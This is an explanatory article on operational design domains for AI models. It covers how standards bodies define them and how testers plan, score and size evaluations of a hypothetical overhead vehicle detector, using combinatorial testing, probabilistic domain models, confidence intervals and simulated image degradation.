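# Operational design domains for AI: limiting a model to the conditions it was tested in

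## What is an operational design domain?

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which developers intend an automated system to work and operators may use it. The term comes from automated driving. Regulators, engineers and armed forces now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) models, including those that recognise objects in images.

Suppose a company builds a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. In tests on several thousand pictures of desert, all taken around midday, it finds nine vehicles in ten. An army then uses it in a snowy region, where the ground is white instead of tan, the shadows are long, and snow hides half of each truck. The model might still find nine vehicles in ten, or it might find two, and the army can't know which from the desert tests. An operational design domain for this model would specify the ground cover,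 light and camera angles that the tests covered, and would exclude snow until someone had tested the model on it.

### Definitions in driving and aviation

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". Later standards borrow this wording from J3016, which is published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. The conditions include limits of environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per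 hour. A brief change in conditions does not automatically count as leaving the ODD. In another SAE example, a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines can continue through a short stretch of faded paint with the help of a digital map or the car ahead, but over a longer stretch it has to prompt a person to take over.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, adapted this definition for machine learning in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). EASA applies the ODD to an "AI/ML constituent", a bounded package of hardware and software that contains at least one machine-learning model, along with the ordinary code that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. The ODD is the set of conditions in which this package should function as intended. EASA asks for more detail than SAE does. An aviation ODD lists operating parameters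 and gives each one a range and a distribution, meaning how often each value is likely to occur. Where the safe range of one parameter depends on another, the ODD must reflect that dependence. For instance, a landing camera might work in low sun or in thin fog, but not in both at once.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objected that SAE never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", so that two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently. His remedy is to describe the surroundings by attributes, each with its possible values, and to write the ODD as a finite list of statements about them. His example has three:

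- road type = motorway
- pedestrians present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The vehicle is inside its ODD only while all three operating conditions are met. In this approach, an operating condition is a single describable feature of a situation that may affect performance and that a person or a computer can check.

Such a list covers only the features someone thought to name. If the ODD of the desert model specifies light, camera height and viewing angle but not ground cover, a picture of a snowfield at noon can meet every condition. EASA calls such an input a "novelty", meaning that it lies inside the ODD as written but would fall outside if one more parameter were added.

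### Designed for, tested in and met in use

People use "ODD" loosely to mean the conditions the designers had in mind, the conditions in which testers have measured the system, or the conditions it will actually meet, though these can differ a good deal.

J3016 is about the designers' intent. SAE states that the document imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of a system's performance. According to SAE, manufacturers assign a level of automation to a feature based on what they designed it to do, because no complete set of tests could verify the level. *NIST Proposes Operating Envelope Specification Concept to Support Automated Driving Safety* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise describes the ODD as a way for manufacturers to express design intent. The maker of the desert model could in good faith write "all terrain" in such a document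 even if it had no pictures of snow.

A performance envelope is the set of conditions in which test results show that a model meets a stated requirement, such as finding at least 85% of vehicles. The British standards body, BSI (2023), uses the term target operational domain for the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience in deployment, and notes that some of these may lie outside the ODD. In the opening example, the target operational domain is the snowy region, but the performance envelope covers only the desert.

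From here on, ODD means the conditions that testers have covered and someone with authority has allowed. This definition is stricter than SAE's and suits AI models better, because stating which conditions a model is intended for gives users no evidence about its errors. Shakeri uses the related phrase "operational domain" for everything a vehicle could encounter, while EASA uses it for the conditions for which engineers designed the whole system containing the model.

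### From the flight envelope to AI models

Aircraft engineers were setting bounds of this kind before they were called ODDs. A flight envelope specifies, at a minimum, the combinations of altitude and speed in which a type of aircraft must operate properly, and flying outside it is usually dangerous. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the flight envelope as its worked example, for a hypothetical machine-learning component that operates during take-off. It specifies speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

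Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so unless the designers exclude them, the component will meet speeds of perhaps Mach 0.5 in service. Records of take-offs from below sea level are also too scarce to train a model, so the model itself is limited to altitudes at or above sea level. The region the designers specified therefore omits speeds the aircraft will reach and includes altitudes the data don't support. These mismatches arise with only two operating parameters, and an image model has far more.

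The name came from work on road vehicles. According to NIST, a research consortium called the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership first proposed it. SAE used "driving mode" instead in the first version of J3016, issued in 2014, but later rejected that term as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that make up an ODD. Aviation then readopted the idea in its new form, though the rules are unfinished. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) lists a proposed set of detailed specifications from November 2025 and a proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper from June 2026. In rail, a German specification of 2025 defines the ODD for any "given AI system" on the railway. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends this specification as a model for other fields. Heidy Khlaaf, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based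 Systems*, proposed writing ODDs for AI systems in general, including models that handle both text and images.

### Why learned models need stated limits

Ordinary software also has limits, but engineers can find them by reading the rules that programmers wrote. If a braking program looks up stopping distances in a table that ends at 130 km/h, anyone who opens the code can see that it has no answer for higher speeds. As Kaakai and colleagues explain, a statistical algorithm infers a machine-learning model's behaviour from data, instead of developers specifying and programming it. The result is a large set of numerical parameters, and engineers cannot read them to see whether the model works on sand or fails on snow.

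*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they lack a full specification. Its example is a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Nobody can write down what every runway looks like in pixels, so engineers supply examples. They can still set limits on the aircraft's position and speed and on the weather, but these limits do not always match the ones that matter for the images. Deep neural networks, the kind of model used in most image recognition, also tend to report high confidence when they are wrong, so a model's confidence score is a poor way to detect unfamiliar conditions.

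The contrast with ordinary software is one of degree, since large conventional programs also contain faults that no one reading the code has found. The difference is still enough for EASA to treat the two differently. In its 2024 concept paper, the agency said it would at first limit models trained on labelled examples to components below the highest levels of criticality, partly because there were not yet methods for showing compliance at the highest levels.

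### Data and scores

Training data are the examples an algorithm uses to set a model's parameters. In this case, they are desert photographs with every vehicle marked. Test data are examples that engineers hold back from training to measure the finished model, such as a thousand other desert photographs. Ground truth is the answer testers treat as correct when they score each output, such as a record of where the trucks were parked when the aircraft flew over. Ground truth can be wrong. If analysts mark the test photographs by eye and miss a truck under snow, a model that finds the truck will lose a point.

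Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use, as when the desert model receives pictures of snow. Dario and colleagues distinguish changes in the form of the data, caused by weather, lighting or a different sensor, from changes in its content, such as a type of vehicle missing from the training data. Models sometimes do well despite a shift, and they also sometimes fail on inputs very similar to their training data.

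In 2021, an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program did well in perfect conditions and very badly after a subtle change, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reported that the program was trained on a single missile seen at a slant, then had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence rating was 90%, as Military Times later recounted. These figures come from the public remarks of one general, Daniel Simpson. The viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the figures don't show which change caused the failure. To find out, testers would have to vary one condition at a time.

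Such tests often use three scores. The detection rate is the share of targets that the model finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags as targets. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are targets. The table shows invented results for the vehicle model in two places, each with 1,000 non-vehicle objects such as sheds and boulders.

| Score | 100 vehicles present | 10 vehicles present |
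|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90 of 100 found: 90% | 9 of 10 found: 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 30 of 1,000 flagged: 3% | 30 of 1,000 flagged: 3% |
| Precision | 90 of 120 flags correct: 75% | 9 of 39 flags correct: 23% |

The model is equally good in both places by the first two scores. In the emptier one, though, three flags in four are false. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of all objects that are vehicles, then

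precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

As vehicles become rarer, *p* falls and so does precision. The frequency of targets is therefore an operating condition too, which is one practical reason EASA insists on distributions as well as ranges. If a tester reports 75% precision without saying how many vehicles were in the pictures, a user in the second place learns very little about the precision to expect there.

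### Measure, decide, enforce

Limiting a model to the conditions it was tested in takes three steps. First, testers choose the operating conditions that might matter, run the model in each and record its errors. Defence organisations call this work test and evaluation (T&E), a term that also covers judging what the results mean for the system's use. T&E produces the performance envelope.

Next, someone with authority decides which of those conditions to allow, based on the test results and on their risk tolerance, which is the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept for a given use. If the vehicle model finds 60% of vehicles on snow, for example, that may be good enough for sorting a backlog of photographs so that analysts first open the ones most likely to show vehicles, but far too low for warning a convoy of what lies ahead. The same model, with the same test results, can therefore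 have a different ODD for each use.

The last step is to enforce the limit. This can be done with an order that forbids use over snow, training that teaches operators to recognise the boundary, or a runtime monitor, a component that checks during use whether the system is still within its approved conditions. For the vehicle model, a monitor could estimate the snow cover in each picture and withhold the results if it exceeds a set amount.

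All three steps depend on the scores, which depend on ground truth. For an identification model, which classifies objects, testers can in principle check whether the shape was a truck. It is much less clear what they would check for target nomination, which means proposing a particular object, place or person for attack.

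## How are the conditions of use turned into a test plan?

A test plan needs a list of operating conditions and the values to try for each one. A condition like "a snowy region" is too vague, because two testers could photograph different snow under different skies and both report having covered it.

### Attributes and values

*Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 34503, sorts the driving conditions for automated vehicles under three headings. Scenery elements stay in place, like roads, junctions and bridges. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each heading is divided into narrower attributes. For example, "environmental conditions" includes "weather", which includes "rainfall", which includes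 light rain of less than 2.5 mm an hour.

A broad attribute includes everything below it, so a developer who writes "rainfall" has included cloudbursts. If the vehicle can only handle light rain, the developer has to go down a level and state the limit. ISO also requires an objective measurement for each attribute and, like EASA, a statement of how attributes depend on each other, such as a lower speed limit in rain.

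Developers then compare their test scenarios with the list to see which conditions the tests leave out. Some tests should cross the boundary or start outside it, to check that the system does not engage there. ISO treats all the attributes as equally important, which is little help to a tester who can run only a few tests. The branches are also designed for roads, so a downward-facing detector on an aircraft needs others, such as camera angle. ISO lets users add attributes if they justify them and put them in the right place in the tree.

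### Standard and extended conditions in target recognition

Military engineers faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they tried to recognise vehicles in radar images. The US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded this work through the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR). The programme used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. Its public dataset contains images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer.

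MSTAR researchers separate standard from extended operating conditions. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) explains that a standard test mostly uses the same individual vehicles in the same configurations as the training images, seen from somewhat different directions. Typically, the radar looks down at 17° from the horizontal (the depression angle) in the training images and at 15° in the test images. An extended test makes a substantial change to the conditions. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists changes in viewing angle, moved parts such as a turned turret, different configurations, partial obstruction, and differences between vehicles of one type.

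Keydel and colleagues warned that recognisers that compare new images with measured examples can handle only the scenarios in their reference data. To avoid this limit, the MSTAR programme used models to predict how a target would look in a new situation. Neural networks trained on MSTAR images learn from measured examples, so the warning applies to them too.

Researchers still test networks this way. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) uses nine operating conditions and groups the extended ones by sensor, target and environment. In *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), a network trained at 17° identified more than 94% of vehicles correctly at 30°, and 98.36% when the vehicles' configurations varied. The varied configurations appeared only at 15° and 17°, so the scores don't show how the network would do with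 an altered tank at 30°. Changing one condition at a time avoids the confusion in the Air Force's missile test, but it misses any failure that occurs only when two conditions change at once.

*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, found that researchers had created so many versions of the standard and extended tests that their algorithms could not be compared directly. "Passed under extended conditions" therefore means little unless the tester also gives the values of those conditions.

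### 648 combinations and 12 tests

Suppose that an army wants to test an overhead vehicle detector, and its engineers settle on six operating conditions:

- sensor type: colour camera or thermal camera
- viewing angle: overhead, steep or shallow
- ground cover: sand, grass, paving or snow
- light: high sun, low sun or overcast
- concealment: in the open, partly hidden or under netting
- object size: small (a car), medium (a truck) or large (a truck with a trailer)

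These values make 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 648 combinations, 162 of them with snow. Each combination needs many images, because an error rate can hardly be estimated from one, so few test budgets would cover every combination.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by assuming that most failures come from one condition or from two acting together. Testers choose a small set of combinations in which every pair of values appears at least once. The detector has 134 such pairs, including snow with low sun and netting with a thermal camera. No plan can cover them in fewer than 12 tests, because four ground covers and three viewing angles make 12 pairs and each test can contain only one of those. Twelve tests are also enough, as this plan shows:

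| Test | Ground | Angle | Light | Concealment | Size | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sand | overhead | high sun | open | small | colour |
| 2 | sand | steep | low sun | partly hidden | medium | thermal |
| 3 | sand | shallow | overcast | netting | large | colour |
| 4 | grass | overhead | low sun | netting | small | thermal |
| 5 | grass | steep | overcast | open | medium | colour |
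| 6 | grass | shallow | high sun | partly hidden | large | thermal |
| 7 | paving | overhead | overcast | partly hidden | medium | colour |
| 8 | paving | steep | high sun | netting | large | thermal |
| 9 | paving | shallow | low sun | open | small | colour |
| 10 | snow | overhead | low sun | open | large | thermal |
| 11 | snow | steep | overcast | partly hidden | small | thermal |
| 12 | snow | shallow | high sun | netting | medium | colour |

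The plan leaves out 636 combinations. It includes snow with low sun, snow with a small vehicle, and low sun with a small vehicle, but never all three together. If long shadows on snow hide cars but not trucks, the detector could pass all 12 tests and still fail in the 18 combinations that include all three values. The plan covers 234 of the 528 possible triples of values, and covering them all would take at least 36 tests.

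A failure is also hard to interpret. If the detector does badly in test 12, the cause could be the snow, the shallow angle, the netting or some combination of these. To find out which, the testers would have to repeat the test, changing one value at a time.

Testers can also use the same counting to check images they already have. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible value combinations, usually pairs, that appear in a dataset. A collection of desert pictures, all on sand in high sun, that included every combination of the other four conditions would contain 68 of the 134 pairs (51%) but only 54 of the 648 full combinations (8%). A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester says whether it counts pairs, triples or full combinations. Coverage also doesn't measure performance, so the detector may do badly even on a dataset with full coverage.

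### Combinations that never occur

Some combinations of conditions are impossible or never arise where the system will work. Kaakai and colleagues sort the inputs to an aviation model by where they lie relative to its ODD, using the take-off envelope described earlier. The examples below are for the model itself, which covers Mach 0 to 0.4 from sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
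|---|---|---|
| Nominal | inside the ODD, and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | several parameters at their limits, in a combination that does not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet |
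| Outlier | outside the ODD | Mach 0.5 at sea level |
| Inlier | wrongly placed inside the ODD by a data error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing from the list | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

Kaakai and colleagues place the combination of Mach 0 and 15,000 feet outside the ODD, although each value is within its own range. They exclude it because an aircraft at that point would have to be standing on a runway at 15,000 feet, and no such runway exists, so a test there would be wasted.

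The vehicle detector may have similar gaps. Suppose that where the army operates, the sun is always low when there is snow on the ground. Then 54 of the 648 combinations are impossible because they pair snow with high sun. Test 12 is one of them, but it is also the plan's only test of netting on snow, so the testers have to build a new plan instead of just deleting that test. On a tropical mountain, though, snow under a high sun is ordinary. The testers therefore have to decide which combinations are impossible for each target operational domain, and if they wrongly rule one out, they leave a real condition untested.

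### Deriving the conditions from records

Experts usually make these decisions. An alternative is to work them out from records of the conditions a system has already met. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this in five steps:

1. Treat each record as a point whose coordinates are parameters such as altitude and speed. Separate any points known to lie outside the intended conditions, and hold back some of the rest for step 5.
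2. Merge points that are closer together than the recording equipment can distinguish, so that an hour spent in one state doesn't count as thousands of different conditions.
3. Give each remaining point *i* a score, *αᵢ*(*x*), that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 as a condition *x* gets further away. The score falls slowly around points with close neighbours and quickly around isolated ones.
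4. Combine the scores with the formula *α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *αᵢ*(*x*)). A condition that scores 0.6 from one point and 0.5 from another gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
5. Narrow the scores near any point known to be outside until its combined score is below a set limit. Then use the held-back points to choose a threshold that excludes no more than an agreed share of genuine conditions, such as 10%.

The team tested this method on preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The correct region for each was already known, so they could check the results. They started with 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and checked each result against a million new conditions. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the known region. But at the 10% setting, it accepted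 only 59% of the test conditions that belonged to the vertical region and 46% of those that belonged to the horizontal one, because large parts of both regions contained no recorded states.

Christensen and colleagues also removed a block of conditions from the vertical data and tested whether their method would exclude it. A convex hull, which is a simple boundary stretched around the remaining points, wrongly accepted 54.7% of the removed conditions. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once they had marked the block as outside the domain.

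The method is cautious about gaps in the data, but it identifies where the data are dense, which may not be where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it includes a dangerous condition if the records contain it and excludes a valid one if they don't. Testers can use the result to see which combinations have occurred, but they still have to measure errors there. For the vehicle detector, the method would omit netting on snow if no earlier flight had photographed any.

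### Treating the domain as a probability distribution

Twelve equally weighted tests are also a poor guide to how often the detector will be wrong in service. Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At the ratio he gives for Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

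His remedy is to attach probabilities to the list of conditions. An engineer first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur, their attributes and their relations, and divides each attribute into classes. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case, such as one of the detector's 648. The engineer then estimates how often each class occurs on its own and writes simple functions to describe dependencies between classes, such as skiers being unlikely in hot, dry places. Algorithms use these estimates and functions to calculate a probability for each combination, so the engineer does not have to estimate all 648 separately.

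Testers draw cases at random according to those probabilities, and the number they draw depends on the accuracy they need to demonstrate. They can also reweight existing results from a differently balanced set. Wiesbrock also gives a rule for how finely to divide the conditions, which users of the ISO tree have to decide for themselves. Engineers should keep splitting a class until the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within it. If the detector works in fresh snow but not in patchy snow, "snow" is too broad a class. He admits that engineers can rarely do this systematically.

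His main demonstration is a model of the surroundings for automatic train operation, including the weather, track, signals and road crossings. It shows how an engineer can write down a large domain in this form. As evidence that the method improves test results, he cites earlier experiments in which even rough probability models did significantly better than combinatorial selection.

The average over a representative sample can still hide dangerously poor performance in one condition. Suppose 5% of the vehicles the detector meets are on snow, and it finds 20% of those and 90% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%, which meets a requirement of 85%. Wiesbrock gives a similar case of a train system that meets its overall limit for missing people on the track while missing dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. He would hold the condition in question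 fixed and test it separately, using the probabilities only for the other conditions. An ODD needs separate results for each condition, however rare, because a commander can't decide from an average whether to allow use over snow.

The probabilities may also change once the detector is in use, because an enemy who learns that netting defeats it will use more netting. A train's surroundings don't adapt to its camera in this way.

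### What US defence guidance asks of test planners

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams on these choices. It recommends that the teams begin while developers are still collecting data. It also recommends that they work with the system's users to check that the training and test data match the expected operating environment and the way people will use the system. The department concedes that there are few measures of this match, so teams will probably have to rely on expert judgement until they have test results.

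It names measures for comparing datasets, including combinatorial coverage and a variant that counts the combinations present in one set and missing from another. Test data too similar to the training data give no information about new conditions, but if they are too different, the model may fail without the testers learning much from the failure.

The department also asks testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, because these may need different methods. Design of experiments, the standard statistical way to choose a limited number of test points, can estimate the average, but it assumes that performance changes smoothly between those points. An aircraft's performance mostly does, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for most learned models, and they can perform poorly at scattered places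 throughout the range instead of at its edges. The guidebook therefore suggests using denser and more widely spread test points than usual, and adding sequential tests, in which testers use each result to choose their next attempt to make the system fail.

For the vehicle detector, this would mean running something like the 12-test plan and then testing conditions close to those that gave the weakest results. If the detector did badly on test 11, the next tests might keep the snow and the small vehicle but change the light, which would lead the testers to the low-sun combination that the original plan missed. Automated search tools need an approved simulation to run in, and they can vary only what it contains.

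The guidebook also summarises frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which divide testing into four overlapping areas: the model alone, the people who use it, its integration with other equipment, and its performance in realistic missions. The second area includes checking whether operators know the system's limits. For mission tests, the CDAO suggests prioritising edge cases and conditions with little training data. It also warns that current methods rely on the false assumption that testers can predict an AI system's performance from a small number of test points. The Department of Defense says the CDAO wants new methods, but the same framework still relies on design of experiments, which has this limitation.

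The test plan should also include the choice of score. In the department's example, a contractor earns rewards for detecting chemical attacks, so it trains a detector that rarely misses one. The detector may score well on the contractor's measure but raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it.

### Factors that nobody listed

Suppose crews drove all the test vehicles to the site shortly before the aircraft flew over. The engines would still be warm, and warm engines show up brightly in a thermal image. Engine temperature isn't one of the six conditions, so the detector could pass in all 648 combinations, with 100% combinatorial coverage, and still miss vehicles that had been parked overnight.

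The newer methods have the same weakness. Flight records reveal the problem only if they include engine temperature, and a probability model covers only the classes its author wrote down. ISO says that in practice no ODD will list everything a vehicle may meet.

A runtime monitor is unlikely to reveal a missing parameter either. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if engineers could detect a novelty during use, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. A monitor can sometimes catch the consequence, such as an output outside its plausible range, but a missed vehicle produces no output to check. Engineers usually discover a missing parameter when they investigate unexpected results from testing or service, or when they review the ODD, and they then add it to the list. Adding engine temperature as warm or cold gives the detector 1,296 combinations, and all the earlier tests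 were in the warm half.

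## How is performance mapped, and how much data does the map need?

A performance map is a table or chart of a model's error rate in each operating condition. Testers make one by recording the conditions of every test image, scoring the model separately in each condition and estimating the uncertainty of each score. Where they have too few images, they add altered or simulated ones. They then look for the conditions in which performance falls, because the edge of the performance envelope lies near them.

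### Scoring each condition separately

For the vehicle detector, every object in the test set needs a correct answer and a value for each of the six conditions. Sensor type and viewing angle can come from the aircraft's records, but someone usually has to look at the image to judge concealment. This work is slow and easy to do badly. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI, first used volunteers from the armed services to label images. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that the volunteers labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling.

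DataEval, a software library for test engineers, automates some of the checks. It counts the labels in each class, flags corrupt, unusual and duplicate images, and measures how evenly the recorded conditions are spread. Testers can use it to select a subset, such as pictures taken in low light, and score the model on that subset alone. It also predicts how a model's performance would change with more data and where the improvement would level off.

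The overall score depends on the mix of test images. Suppose the detector is right about 95% of objects in desert and 30% in snow. If 90% of the test images show desert and the rest show snow, the overall score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%. If half of them show snow, the same model scores 62.5%. The detector would meet a requirement of 85% as long as snow made up less than about 15% of the test set, so a contractor could turn a fail into a pass by adding desert images. A user who has the two separate scores can calculate the overall score for any mix of desert and snow.

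False alarms need a separate score in each condition too, since a detector may mistake snow-covered boulders for vehicles.

### How many objects each score needs

A score from a few objects can be far from the model's true rate. If the detector finds 18 of 20 vehicles on snow, it scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Testers calculate such an interval by a method that, over many repeated tests, would include the true rate about 95% of the time. The version used here is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. For a score *s* from *n* objects, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

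[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Vehicles found | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

Samples of 20 and 100 vehicles are too small to show that this detector meets a required detection rate of at least 85%, and 200 vehicles are only just enough. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many objects.

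Small samples cause a further problem when someone uses the map to choose an ODD. If the detector's true detection rate were 80% in all 648 combinations, and testers tried 20 vehicles in each, it would score 90% or better in about 134 combinations by luck. A commander who allowed the detector to be used only in those combinations would expect it to find at least 90% of vehicles, but it would still find only 80%. Testers can guard against this by retesting the chosen combinations with new images.

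Some uses require errors to be so rare that a test may produce none, even if the true error rate isn't zero. If the true rate is *e*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *e* gives about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. To support a limit of 0.1%, they need 3,000 error-free trials.

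A single error in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%, so testers who allow for one error need about 473 trials to support a 1% limit. Labeling mistakes also count against the model. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a set of 300 will contain about three wrong labels, and even a perfect detector will seem to make errors.

The testers need 194,400 labelled objects to have 300 for each of the 648 combinations. Adding warm and cold engines to the list doubles that to 388,800. Even then, if the true error rate were exactly 1% in every combination, about 64 of the 1,296 combinations would show no errors by chance.

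Testers need fewer objects if they score single values or pairs of values instead of full combinations, because each object then counts towards several scores. The table gives the minimum number of objects needed for every score to be based on at least 300.

| What testers score | Number of scores | Labelled objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single values, such as snow | 18 | 1,200 |
| Pairs, such as snow with low sun | 134 | 3,600 |
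| Triples, such as snow, low sun and a small vehicle | 528 | at least 10,800 |
| Full combinations | 648 | 194,400 |

Scores that need less data are also less informative. The testers could collect 3,600 objects by repeating each of the 12 tests in the earlier plan 300 times. All their evidence on snow in low sun would then come from test 10, which shows large vehicles in the open, directly below a thermal camera. If they spread the 3,600 objects evenly over all the combinations instead, the score for snow in low sun would cover every size of vehicle, but each full combination would get fewer than six objects. The score would also be an average, so it could hide a failure on small vehicles. Most testers will have to accept a coarse map and focus their remaining effort on conditions where they have some reason to expect trouble.

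### Video frames are not separate trials

These calculations assume independent trials, in which the result of one doesn't help to predict the result of the next. Consecutive video frames aren't independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 300 pictures of a parked truck in ten seconds, all with the same snow and light. If the detector misses the truck in the first frame, it will probably miss it in the second.

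Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If a clip has *m* frames, and *r* is the correlation between the detector's results in any two of them, the clip is worth about

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames count as two trials, and with a correlation of 0.1 they count as about ten. Filming for longer hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*.

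The correlation between frames is rarely perfect. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Manson, Manson describes how Maven's first algorithms examined each frame separately, so detections flickered on and off and distracted the operators. A tester who counted each of those frames would record both hits and misses, but they would all concern one object in one place. It is safer to treat each encounter with a vehicle as a single trial, or to keep whole clips together when calculating the interval. For 300 trials on snow, the testers need about 300 separate encounters, preferably with different vehicles, on different days and in different places.

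### Filling gaps with altered images

An army may need its detector before the next winter, or may have no access to the enemy's vehicles. Testers can partly fill such gaps in their data by altering images they already have. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is open-source software for this purpose. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, by RichardWebster and Veenhuis, two engineers at the software company Kitware, demonstrates it step by step. They use a single drone photograph for brevity, and advise testers to use a more representative set for a real evaluation.

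An off-the-shelf detector found 23 objects in the clear photograph: 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle. The engineers then added haze at 30 strengths, from 0 to 2.7, and ran the detector on each version. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines missed objects and false detections into one number. Here, a score of 1 means the results match those for the clear image. The score fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at a haze strength of about 2.5. At a strength of about 1, the detector was already missing the small objects and those in the background. The engineers conclude, as an example, that using the detector at haze strengths above 1.5 would require further training or some other remedy.

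They also added up to 275 water droplets to the lens. The score fell again, but less regularly, because the effect depended on the droplets' positions as well as their number. They therefore recommend repeating this test with several random arrangements.

This demonstration uses the detector's own output on the clear image as ground truth. If the detector missed a truck there, missing it again in haze does not lower the score, and finding it counts as a false alarm. The score therefore measures how much haze changes the detector's output, not how often that output is correct. A tester with labelled images can use the labels as ground truth instead. The haze strength also has no physical unit, so it can't go into an ODD until someone has matched it to something an operator can measure, such as visibility in metres. The toolkit offers the haze effect for mist, fog and snow, but haze can at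 best imitate falling snow, not snow that covers part of a truck.

Other effects in NRTK model the physics of the camera and the air, including vibration, poor focus, sensor noise and turbulence. Engineers can use them to estimate, before building anything, how much vibration a detector will tolerate or the altitude at which turbulence begins to affect it. NRTK adds these conditions to a test set, whereas DataEval checks what the set contains and does not test for this kind of robustness.

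Government testers especially need such substitutes, because contractors often own the training and test data and need not share them. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining evidence from sources of differing realism. Its co-authors include an official from the Pentagon's operational test office. Their example is a system that finds and tracks people and vehicles in drone video. They blurred the original video in two ways to imitate poorer cameras, and also flew two drones with cameras of different quality. A heat map of the errors showed that most missing or incorrect detections were near the edges of the picture. Position in the frame is therefore also worth recording, though it isn't one of the vehicle detector's six conditions.

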